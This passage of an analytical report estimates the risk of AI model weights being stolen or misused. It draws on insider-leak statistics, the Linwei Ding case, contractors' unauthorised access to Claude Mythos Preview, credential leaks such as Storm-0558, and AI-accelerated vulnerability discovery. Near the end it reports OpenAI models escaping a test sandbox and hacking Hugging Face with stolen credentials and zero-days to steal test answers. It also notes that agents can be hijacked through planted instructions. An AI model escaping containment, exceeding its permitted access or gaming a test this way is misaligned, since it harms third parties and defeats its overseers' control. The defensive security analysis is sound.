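The independent case in the table also assumes that each disloyal person is active for only a year. More than a quarter of the spies Herbig studied lasted five years or longer. If everyone who turned stayed in place for five years, a group of 1,000 would contain an average of 0.5 disloyal people at any moment, with a 9% chance of at least two.

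A developer can make collusion harder by having a computer choose the second approver at random, so that two disloyal people rarely get to approve each other's requests. It could also draw approvers from different teams or organisations. But the rule can still fail if a loyal approver accepts every request without reading it or is afraid to refuse a superior.

Senior staff sometimes steal from their employers. In 2026 a US court sentenced Peter Williams, a former general manager at a defence contractor, to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million for selling components of hacking tools to a Russian broker. He had exploited his senior role, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager of U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026).

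### How long large groups keep secrets

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate p from secrets that had come out. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), he wanted to know whether thousands of people could have hidden something like a faked moon landing. He gave the chance that a secret shared by N people has come out after t years as

L(t) = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

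The part inside the outer brackets, after the t, is the insider formula, which Grimes used as a rate of exposure per year.

Grimes estimated p, the yearly chance that any one person leaks a secret, from three cases. For PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), he assumed that up to 30,000 people kept the secret for about six years. For the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, he assumed up to 6,700 people and 25 years. For a scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI, he assumed up to 500 people and six years. He used the lowest of the three rates, about four leaks per million people per year, to favour the conspirators. At that rate, a secret shared by about 2,500 people has a 5% chance of coming out within five years. A faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would have had a 95% chance of coming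 out within 3.7 years.

The PRISM estimate depends on a single person, Edward Snowden, who worked for NSA contractors. Although he had been vetted for a top-secret clearance, he acted alone to copy classified documents and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. A congressional committee later estimated that he had copied about 1.5 million documents.

On PubPeer, a website where researchers criticise published papers, commenters objected that Grimes could study only secrets that had failed, because nobody can count those that held. Leaving those out makes his p too high. The commenters pointed to Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, whose staff kept their work secret for about thirty years. That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because even with Grimes's p, a secret shared by 10,000 people has about a 30% chance of lasting thirty years.

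Another of his choices makes p too low. He used the NSA's entire staff of roughly 30,000 as N, but far fewer people can have known about PRISM. If N was smaller, each person who knew must have been more likely to leak.

The formula has mathematical problems too. It treats a probability, which can never be more than 1, as a yearly rate, so the calculated chance of exposure takes at least three years to reach 95%, no matter how many people know. Multiplying the yearly chances of silence instead, which gives 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t), shortens the moon-landing estimate from 3.7 years to 1.8. The difference is negligible for a few thousand people. Grimes also considered groups that shrink as members die. For these groups, the formula applies the current, smaller number to all earlier years, so the calculated chance that the secret has already come out can fall over time, which is impossible.

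For model weights, the spread of Grimes's estimates matters more than these errors. The leak rate he chose gives a yearly risk of 0.4% for 1,000 insiders, while the FBI case implies a rate about sixty times as high, which gives 22%. Leaks also differ from thefts, because someone who exposes wrongdoing wants the public to know and may be acting on conscience, while most people who steal weights would want nobody to find out. Grimes's estimate best fits an activist who publishes a model on principle.

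### The theft of Google's trade secrets

The best-documented insider theft from a leading AI company was of information about its computing systems, not model weights. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (2026). The files described Google's chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

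While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his personal computer in December 2023 and left Google within two weeks.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, left the theft convictions in place but threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*).

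On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500.

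In October, the Justice Department was appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding was appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, 2026). On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned his company, a start-up programme that had invested in it, and three related firms.

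In an August ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That is not reassuring, because Ding was still able to keep uploading files for about eleven months. Stealing a model's weights would be easier to notice, but an insider working for a competent intelligence service would have better help. Ding's sentence was also light, given that each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, and this may weaken deterrence.

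### Contractors and Claude Mythos Preview

Ding was an employee, but AI companies also give access to many people they do not employ. Contractors write and rate training examples, test models for dangerous behaviour and maintain equipment, and the developer may know little about how their employers chose them. Contractors made up a growing share of the spies in Herbig's study.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The same day, members of a private group on the chat service Discord began using it without permission. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the group used that person's credentials. They found the model by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming habits, using information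 that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training company.

Bloomberg revealed the access on 21 April, after the group supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The members reportedly described themselves as curious and had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic had found no sign that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

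*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, a security executive at another company, thought such a leak was bound to happen. He said thousands of people probably had access through the partner organisations. The insider formula supports his reasoning, since it gives a yearly risk of 39% for 5,000 people and a p of 1 in 10,000. But this group got in through a contractor that was evaluating the model, so a shorter list of partners would not have kept it out.

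Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 probably describes the same event. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an outsider told the company in April that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets a program use a model. They had used several models with it outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

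The month, the model and the use of a contractor's access all match the Discord case, and 7 to 21 April is exactly two weeks. But the April reports describe one contractor who evaluated models and a guessed address, while the August account describes several data-labelling contractors and a stolen key. These could be details of the same event, since using the address would also require a way to log in, but neither account links them. Anyone counting incidents should therefore treat them as one event unless Anthropic indicates otherwise.

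Nobody took any weights, so Anthropic could end the access completely. The incident was still close to catastrophic access, because the users had no authorisation and the version they reached ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The outcome depended largely on what the users wanted to do.

The same report disclosed a larger problem with contractors. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where people rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. Outside firms vetted these people, and many of those firms had no screening that could have stopped someone seeking a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic thought such a person could probably have got a job testing its models. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off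 the logging of suspicious conversations.

Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that finding it made it more likely that similar gaps remained undiscovered.

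These contractors could not reach the weights, so N excludes them when the danger is theft but includes them when it is unrestrained use by someone permitted to use the model for another purpose. If one in a million people in such a job tried to build a weapon each year, the yearly chance of an attempt among 50,000 of them would be about 5%. Most attempts would fail, but a large workforce can add significant risk even when each member is almost certainly harmless. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February, had left out these platforms.

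### AI agents and the people who direct them

AI agents are a fast-growing class of insider. The Next Web reports that Claude now writes a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products. Anthropic also gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code so it could check a section of the August report for omissions. An agent with this kind of access could cause harm if its training went wrong or if an outsider hid instructions in something it read. Agents have already caused harm, as when OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

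The insider formula does not work for agents, because copies of one model are not independent. They have the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes, whereas employees have different histories. Adding copies may therefore raise the chance of a betrayal only a little, but if one copy betrays the company in some situation, many others may do the same. Two copies of the same model are also a poor substitute for two human approvers, because a trick that fools one will probably fool the other.

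AI agents also have security advantages over human insiders. They have no debts or relatives for a foreign government to exploit. A developer can record everything they do and test them in thousands of simulated situations before giving them access, which it cannot do with an employee. These tests are useful only if the agent behaves the same way in real situations.

If AI agents do more of the work, fewer people may need access to the weights. The NSA tried something similar after Edward Snowden's leaks. In August 2013 its director, Keith Alexander, said the agency was automating work to cut the number of its system administrators by about 90%.

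Suppose a developer does the same and replaces 1,000 people with 50 who direct agents. Each of the 50 can do far more damage and is a more attractive target, so suppose p rises fivefold, to 1 in 2,000. The risk from people still falls from 9.5% a year to about 2.5%. Automation then lowers the total risk if the chance that the agents cause catastrophic access is below about 7% a year.

Nobody can yet measure that chance, and the result also depends on what the 50 people can do. If one of them can order agents to copy the weights and other agents approve the request, automation has removed the colleagues who might have objected. The gain is much more secure if the agents that write code cannot reach the weights and a second person must approve every transfer.

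Automation also doesn't protect against people who can misuse a model without having its weights. A developer could let only a few dozen employees copy a model's weights while tens of thousands of contractors and customers' staff still use versions with few restrictions. The main protections against misuse by these users are filters, logs and quick removal of access, and in the Mythos case Anthropic learned of the problem only when an outsider reported it.

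## Stolen keys and leaked credentials

Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can read it without the key, a secret number that is commonly 256 bits (32 bytes) long. A developer who encrypts two terabytes of weights then has to guard the small key instead of the huge file. Anyone who gets both the encrypted file and the key has the weights. The key would fit on a scrap of paper, so a cap on outgoing data would not stop someone from taking it.

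Other secrets, called credentials, control who may use a system. A password or an API key identifies the user, and a signing key lets its holder vouch for something, such as that a person has logged in. A thief with the right credential may not have to break the encryption, because the system will decrypt the weights for anyone who appears authorised.

Most credentials work only because another system accepts them. The owner of a leaked password can change it on one server, and the old password stops working. A key built into millions of devices is much harder to replace, because the owner has to change every device. Model weights are the extreme case, because nobody can recall or disable a stolen copy.

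Replacing the key that encrypts the weights gives only partial protection. A developer can re-encrypt its copies with a new key and destroy the old one. This stops a thief who has taken the encrypted file but not yet the old key, but not one who already has both. The developer also has to re-encrypt every backup, because it would need the old key to read any backup it missed.

### Microsoft's signing key

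In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators linked to the Chinese government, began reading the email of American officials who dealt with China. The group had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft's email service accepted any login token (a digital pass) signed with that key, so the group could make its own tokens and didn't need anyone's password.

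The fullest account of the attack is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that investigated major cyber incidents. The attackers entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had meant the key only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it open business and government mailboxes too. Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in March 2021. Staff replaced these keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after a major outage linked to that process in 2021. It had no alarm to alert staff to the age of active keys. The Board concluded that the key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys or had set up such an alarm.

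The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, about a month after the first known break-in. It had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alarm, which few other victims had done. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June.

The theft of the key may have gone unnoticed for much longer. Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's network between April and August 2021, but Microsoft had no logs showing the theft. It investigated 46 hypotheses, and nine months after discovering the intrusion it still did not know how or when the group got the key.

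Microsoft replaced the key and announced a company-wide security programme in November 2023. The Board recommended that all cloud companies replace signing keys automatically, for example every month, and store them in isolated systems. It also recommended separate keys for separate customers and a database of every login token issued, so that a system can refuse a token it never issued. At least one large cloud company already followed each of these practices. Google had rebuilt its login systems after a 2009 break-in, and it later linked Storm-0558 to the group behind that attack.

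### DigiNotar

A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file in which a trusted company, called a certificate authority, vouches that a particular key belongs to that site. Browsers accept certificates from any authority on their list, so an intruder who controls one authority can impersonate almost any website.

This happened to DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 2011. The intruder got in on 17 June, and DigiNotar noticed two days later but apparently did nothing, according to *Operation Black Tulip* (l33tdawg, 2011), a summary of the security firm Fox-IT's first findings. Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* describes an attack of nearly six weeks that reached every server used to manage certificates. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete.

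One of the certificates covered Google's websites. According to iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security*, it may have exposed up to 300,000 users in Iran and was cancelled nearly three months after the first traces of the intruder.

Nobody had a full list of the false certificates, so cancelling them one at a time was not enough. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers, which also made its genuine certificates useless, and the company went bankrupt in September 2011. This drastic remedy was quick because a handful of companies could update most of the world's browsers.

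### Keys built into devices

HDCP encrypts video sent between devices, such as from a Blu-ray player to a television. Each device has its own key, and a device whose key leaks can be blacklisted. In September 2010 someone anonymously posted the master key from which all device keys are derived. Intel, which created HDCP, confirmed that the master key could generate working device keys, as reported in HITB's *Intel* (2010). Anyone who has it can make a new device key whenever the old one is blacklisted.

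Nobody knows how long the person who posted the HDCP master key had held it. Techdirt's *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key Is Out* reports that the computer scientist Ed Felten had explained years earlier that such a key must exist, but a supporter of copy protection was still denying its existence in the week of the leak.

Intel had no practical way to change the devices already in people's homes. It relied instead on hundreds of licensed manufacturers continuing to use HDCP, and on laws against devices that break copy protection (TechSpot's *Intel leaked HDCP master key is real but its no big deal*). *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) quotes an assessment that was also reassuring, because using the leaked HDCP key would take custom hardware. Hardware is less of a barrier to using stolen weights, which run on the same kinds of chips that companies rent out every day.

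A more careless failure, PKfail, affected Secure Boot, which checks that the software a computer starts with comes from an approved source. Each device has one master key, the platform key, that controls the whole check. Manufacturers had received sample keys for testing, labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and many left them in the computers they sold. According to TechSpot's *Secure Boot rendered useless over 200 PC models*, the security firm Binarly found such keys in more than 10% of the firmware (built-in device software) it examined, in a collection going back to 2012.

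The secret half of one test key had leaked by 2023, so criminals had at least a year and a half to use it before Binarly disclosed the leak in July 2024. The share of affected devices had been rising until then. Matrosov and Pagani (2025) report in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that it fell sharply afterwards, and that by May 2025 Binarly had found no affected device released that year. Older computers stay exposed until their owners update the firmware or replace the key.

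Publicity about leaked keys helped less with Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks the firmware itself. Computer manufacturers burn a fingerprint of the approved key into the hardware and cannot easily change it later. In 2023, criminals broke into the computer maker MSI and published four of these keys, affecting 116 MSI products. In 2025, Matrosov and Pagani still found new firmware that relied on leaked Boot Guard keys.

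### Secrets in public code

Programmers often paste a password or an API key into their code and then publish the code by mistake. The security company GitGuardian scans public code on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for these leaked credentials. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new ones in 2025, 34% more than in 2024 and about two and a half times the 2021 figure.

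Leaks increased because programmers published more code, not because they became more careless. They published 43% more changes in 2025 than in 2024, while the number of secrets leaked per change fell by about 6%. AI may increase both the number of changes and the rate of leaks per change. Leaked keys for AI services rose by 81%, to nearly 1.3 million. Over the year, changes written with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked secrets about twice as often as the average, but by December their rate had fallen to that of people working without AI.

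The secrets also stay usable for a long time. Of those that worked when GitGuardian found them in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026. The share was 66% for secrets found in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025.

A year earlier, nearly 70% of the 2022 secrets had still worked, so owners were cancelling only about 8% of the remaining ones per year. At that pace, half of the secrets that still work now would still work in about eight years. Owners who don't react early seem to rarely react later. GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear of breaking whatever depends on the old key. The same problem led Microsoft to stop replacing its signing keys.

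GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, and its report promotes them. The total depends on what its software counts as a secret, though the company rescanned earlier years with its newest filter to keep the trend comparable. I trust the survival figures more, because a key either still works or doesn't. However, the sample includes everyone from students to banks, and many of the keys protect nothing important. The data are weak evidence of how often a frontier developer leaks a key, but they do show that people rarely replace leaked keys unless replacement is automatic.

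### The DNSSEC root key

Some keys have a much better record. The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that expose forged answers. Trust in those signatures ultimately depends on a single root key.

The root key stays inside tamper-resistant devices at guarded sites, and no single person can activate it. About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet to use it in a scripted ceremony. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) provides the broadcast and audit footage of the ceremony held in El Segundo, California, on 11 February 2026. The participants signed the next quarter's working key, which does the daily signing, so the root key could go back into storage.

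There has been no known theft of the root key since it came into use in 2010. With only sixteen years of data, the method behind the rule of three does not rule out a yearly risk as high as 17%. The procedure itself, which outsiders can watch from beginning to end, is better evidence that the key is secure.

Replacing the root key has gone less smoothly. The key nominally lasts five years, according to APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), but the first replacement came in October 2018, after eight years, and the second was set for October 2026, eight years later. According to slides from nog.fi, a network operators' group, the second replacement was delayed when the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling, and again when the operators had to abandon a new key because the devices holding it were reaching the end of their lives.

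Every computer that checks DNSSEC signatures must also be set to trust the new key before the old one is retired. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, reported in July 2026 that more than 95% of the computers sending it data were ready.

### Shorter lifetimes and public logs

Web certificates expire, and their maximum lifetime has been falling for more than a decade. Helme traces the early limits in *Cryptographic agility part 1 server certificates*. The later ones come from *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a vote of the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules. If a key leaks at a random moment in a certificate's life, the thief can use the certificate for, on average, half its lifetime.

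| Limit in force from | Longest lifetime | Average time left after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| April 2015 | 39 months | 20 months |
| March 2018 | 825 days | 412 days |
| 2020 | 398 days | 199 days |
| March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| March 2029 | 47 days | 24 days |

From 2012 to 2029, the exposure from each leaked certificate key will have halved about every three years. The yearly risk to weights would need a similarly steady decline. Pressure from Apple is a clear cause of this one. *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty seven days* (Ristić, 2025) recounts that certificate authorities refused to shorten lifetimes voluntarily in 2020, so Apple forced them to accept 398 days. In 2025 Apple proposed 47 days, and no member of the CA/Browser Forum voted against it.

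The Forum prefers expiry to cancellation because cancellation depends on too many steps. Someone has to notice the leak and report it, the authority has to act, and each browser has to receive the cancellation. Expiry needs none of these steps, since the date is in the certificate and browsers enforce it.

Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Stale TLS Certificates* that cutting the limit on certificate lifetimes from 398 to 90 days would reduce outsiders' access to valid keys by 75%, close to the 77% cut in the limit itself. Most of this access came from websites that had changed owner or hosting company. In a summary for the Internet Society, one of the researchers reported that compromised keys affected 493 certificates a day, compared with 9,495 for changes of hosting company.

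Certificate authorities now record the certificates they issue in public logs that nobody can quietly alter, which helps expose false certificates like those at DigiNotar. A company can watch the logs for certificates it never requested, so Google could discover a false certificate for its websites within hours or days. The logs can't be used to detect the theft of a genuine key, because the thief uses the existing certificate and adds no entry.

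However, researchers have also used the logs to trace leaked keys, which are just numbers with nothing to show what they open. *Private Key Leaks in the Wild* (Ferry, Valadon and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of GitGuardian and Google, compared 945,560 leaked keys with years of logs and matched 42,690 of them to certificates. In September 2025, 2,622 of those keys still had a valid certificate. The team sent more than 4,300 emails to warn the owners, and 9% of those contacted replied. It then asked the certificate authorities to cancel the certificates.

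By January 2026, 58% of the 2,622 certificates had expired and 18.5% had been cancelled. The check tested for expiry first, so some certificates counted as expired may have been cancelled before they expired. Still, expiry took care of a large share of them without anyone having to act. GitGuardian claims in its annual report that the authorities eventually cancelled all the certificates, but Ferry and colleagues found 84 that still seemed valid, plus 78 more among those their main check did not cover.

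They also found that a short certificate lifetime achieves little if the owner renews with the same key. One leaked key appeared in 4,614 certificates over three years. Of the valid certificates whose keys had leaked on GitHub, a fifth used keys that had been public for two years or more.

### What would work for weights

Developers cannot give weights an expiry date that a thief's computer would respect. They can give one to the credentials that reach the weights, but how much this helps depends on the thief's speed. Suppose a credential lasts L days and someone steals it at a random moment. If the thief needs m days on average to use it, and is equally likely to succeed at any moment until then, the chance of success before it expires is

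1 − (m/L) × (1 − exp(−L/m))

| Lifetime of the credential | Thief needs a month on average | Thief needs a day | Thief needs an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 92% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 47 days | 50% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1 day | 1.6% | 37% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 0.07% | 2% | 37% |

Shortening a credential's lifetime from 398 days to 47 nearly halves the danger from a thief who acts slowly, but does little against one who acts quickly. A website can recover after a thief has misused its key for a week, but a developer cannot undo the theft of its weights. Credentials that give access to weights should therefore last hours at most. Copying the weights can take several hours, so a one-hour credential could expire during the theft. That would stop the copying only if the system keeps checking the credential during the transfer and the thief cannot get the next one.

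The system that issues short-lived credentials usually relies on a longer-lived key. An attacker will go after that key, as Storm-0558 did. The DNSSEC ceremony is a good model for protecting it, provided the developer can arrange to use the key rarely. The same approach could work for sending weights to a new data centre, which happens seldom enough for several people to meet and check each transfer. It would not work for daily service, because machines have to decrypt the weights whenever they start up.

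A tamper-proof log of every decryption and transfer of the weights would show investigators which copies left through official channels, and when. Microsoft lacked this kind of evidence about its signing key. The log would not stop a thief from running stolen weights, whereas certificate logs let browsers refuse any certificate missing from them. It could be open to outside auditors without being public, since a list of every site that holds the weights would help thieves.

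The Board's recommendation to use separate keys for separate customers would protect model weights less well than email. If a thief steals one customer's key, the other customers' email stays safe. But every data centre that serves a model holds the same weights, so a thief needs the key to only one of them. Separate keys for each data centre would make it easier to trace a theft and to shut down one site, but each additional site is another place to steal the whole model.

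Suppose capable thieves get hold of a credential that reaches the weights once every twenty years, and need a day on average to use it. If credentials last 398 days, this adds about 5 percentage points to the yearly risk. If they last one day it adds 1.8 points, and if they last one hour, 0.1. Replacing credentials more often does not reduce the risk from theft of the issuing key or from attacks that read the weights from a machine that has already decrypted them, so those two risks set the floor.

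## Software flaws when AI finds them for both sides

An outside attacker usually needs a software flaw to read weights from a machine that has already decrypted them. The defender can close a known flaw by installing a fix, but a zero-day has no fix yet. Whether the yearly risk from software can keep falling depends largely on whether zero-days run out.

### Depletion and refill

Suppose a program has N flaws when it goes on sale, and afterwards its makers change it only to fix them. If searchers find each remaining flaw at a rate of b per year, the number left after t years is

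N × exp(−b × t)

The number of discoveries per year shrinks in the same proportion, and the risk tends towards zero. This is the depletion model.

Most programs keep changing, however. If new code adds r flaws a year, the stock settles at r / b, where programmers add flaws as fast as searchers remove them. In this refill model, faster searching shrinks the stock but never empties it, and the number of flaws found each year eventually returns to r regardless of search speed.

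A hypothetical program has 1,000 hidden flaws. Each year, new code adds 100 and searchers find 100. Then AI makes the search ten times as fast.

| | Flaws found that year | Flaws left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1,000 |
| First year | 669 | 431 |
| Second year | 309 | 222 |
| Third year | 177 | 145 |
| Long run | 100 | 100 |

The statistics for the first year look very bad, even though the program is improving faster than ever. But AI also writes code, and if it triples the number of new flaws, the stock of flaws settles at 300 instead of 100.

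### Studies from before AI

Rescorla's mid-2000s paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* tested the depletion model on 1,391 flaws from a US government index. He counted the flaws found in each quarter after release for four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and none showed a clear decline. When he grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in a program, discoveries clearly declined only for the 1999 group.

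Pooling all the flaws produced a falling curve, but Rescorla warned that it exaggerated depletion, because a three-year-old program cannot have any five-year-old flaws. Even this best case for depletion implies that half the flaws remain after about 2.8 years (he gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another). He could not rule out that there was no depletion.

He concluded that if flaws are so plentiful that attackers would rarely have found the same ones as defenders, fixing them prevents few attacks. Meanwhile, attackers can learn from each announcement how to break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix, and many owners take months to install it.

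In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied a more hopeful case, the operating system OpenBSD, whose developers had long put security first. They traced 140 flaws, reported over seven and a half years, to the versions that introduced them, and found that 87 came from the original version of the code. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that searchers had found about two-thirds of all the original flaws.

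The supply of flaws does shrink, at least in code whose owners work at removing them. The decline was slow, though, since the median original flaw lasted at least 2.6 years. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had earlier found a faster decline, which the larger data set corrected. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how many people were searching for flaws, so some of the drop might reflect waning interest.

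Later code introduced the other 53 flaws, as the refill model predicts. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Flaws per line of code fell over time in both programs, but in newly written code the rate fluctuated without lasting improvement. The latest versions also look cleaner than they are, because people have had little time to find their flaws.

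These studies count flaws that defenders learned about, but an attacker cares about the ones that stay secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), uses rare data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit is code that makes use of a flaw. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile.

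At that rate, a state with ten secret exploits would still have seven or eight after five years. Ablon and Bogart concluded that offence might have the advantage. Skilled labour was not much of an obstacle either, since it took a median of 22 days to turn a suitable flaw into a working exploit.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the data set is small and may be atypical. The data set also measures how often flaws became public, not how often a rival found them and kept quiet. Still, the long lifetimes fit the slow depletion of flaws that Ozment and Schechter saw. In the two decades before AI could search for flaws, defenders were probably reducing the number in old code, but so slowly that a patient attacker could still find some to exploit.

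### The flood of reports in 2026

Cisco Talos counted 48,196 publicly recorded flaws in 2025. Halfway through 2026, forecasters expected roughly 66,000 for the year, 46% more than they had first predicted, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). But the total passed 100,000 by mid-November, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI.

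Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year. It credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found that attackers exploited 1.4% of these flaws in the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The share was still near 1.4% in November. By the middle of the year, VulnCheck had attributed 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had exploited only 14 of them.

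However, if the share of flaws that attackers use holds steady while the total grows much larger, the number they use still rises. At 1.4%, a hundred thousand flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers have used, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) added to its list of exploited flaws in 2025. The share also reflects only attacks that someone noticed. If a state quietly used a zero-day once against an AI developer, the attack might not be counted for years.

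These counts fit the first year of the table above, when faster searching finds flaws that were already there. They would fit equally well if AI-written code were adding flaws faster than before. We can distinguish the two explanations only by seeing whether reports of flaws in old, unchanged code start to fall.

Also, finding a flaw removes it from the stock only if someone fixes it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its strongest hacking models to look for flaws in widely used software. It had reported more than 23,000 findings by mid-2026, according to VulnCheck, but only 126 had been published in the public catalogue of flaws. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) described a critical VulnCheck review of the project's public ledger. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic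 had reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% were marked as fixed.

Some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger doesn't show, and many of the reports were probably recent. But a model can examine thousands of programs at once, while a maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, has to confirm each report, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. If reports arrive faster than maintainers can handle them, flaws stay unfixed for longer.

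### Why the delay before repair sets the risk

Suppose attackers find a particular flaw at a rate of A per year and defenders at a rate of D, and that repair takes L years after defenders find it. Attackers miss their chance only if defenders find the flaw first and attackers then fail to find it during the repair. The chance that attackers get it in time is therefore

1 − D / (A + D) × exp(−A × L)

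With A at 0.1, D at 0.4 and a repair time of three months, this comes to 22%. The next table shows what happens if AI speeds up both sides' searches by the same factor.

| Speed of searching, both sides | Repair still takes three months | Repair speeds up by the same factor |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 22% | 22% |
| 10 times | 38% | 22% |
| 100 times | 93% | 22% |

Equal progress in finding flaws favours attackers unless repair speeds up too, because a faster attacker can find many more flaws in the three months a repair takes. If only defenders searched ten times as fast, the chance would drop to about 5%, which is the argument for giving defenders a new model before anyone else.

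The formula assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so each repair is more likely to break an exploit that an attacker already holds. This would raise RAND's 5.7% and shorten the time a stockpile of exploits stays useful. Attackers would also be likely to soon find the flaws waiting in a maintainer's queue.

Once a fix is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, so an AI developer needs to install the fix before they can exploit the flaw. It can do this on its own servers if it is willing to interrupt its service within hours. For equipment and code from others, it must wait for them to supply a fix, so the time it takes to protect the weights depends on its slowest supplier.

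### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had weakened their trained refusals and confined them to a test environment with limited network access. No person had told the models to attack anyone, but they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and zero-days.

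*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the break-in to 11 July. Hugging Face shut the intruders out two days later. On 16 July, it disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

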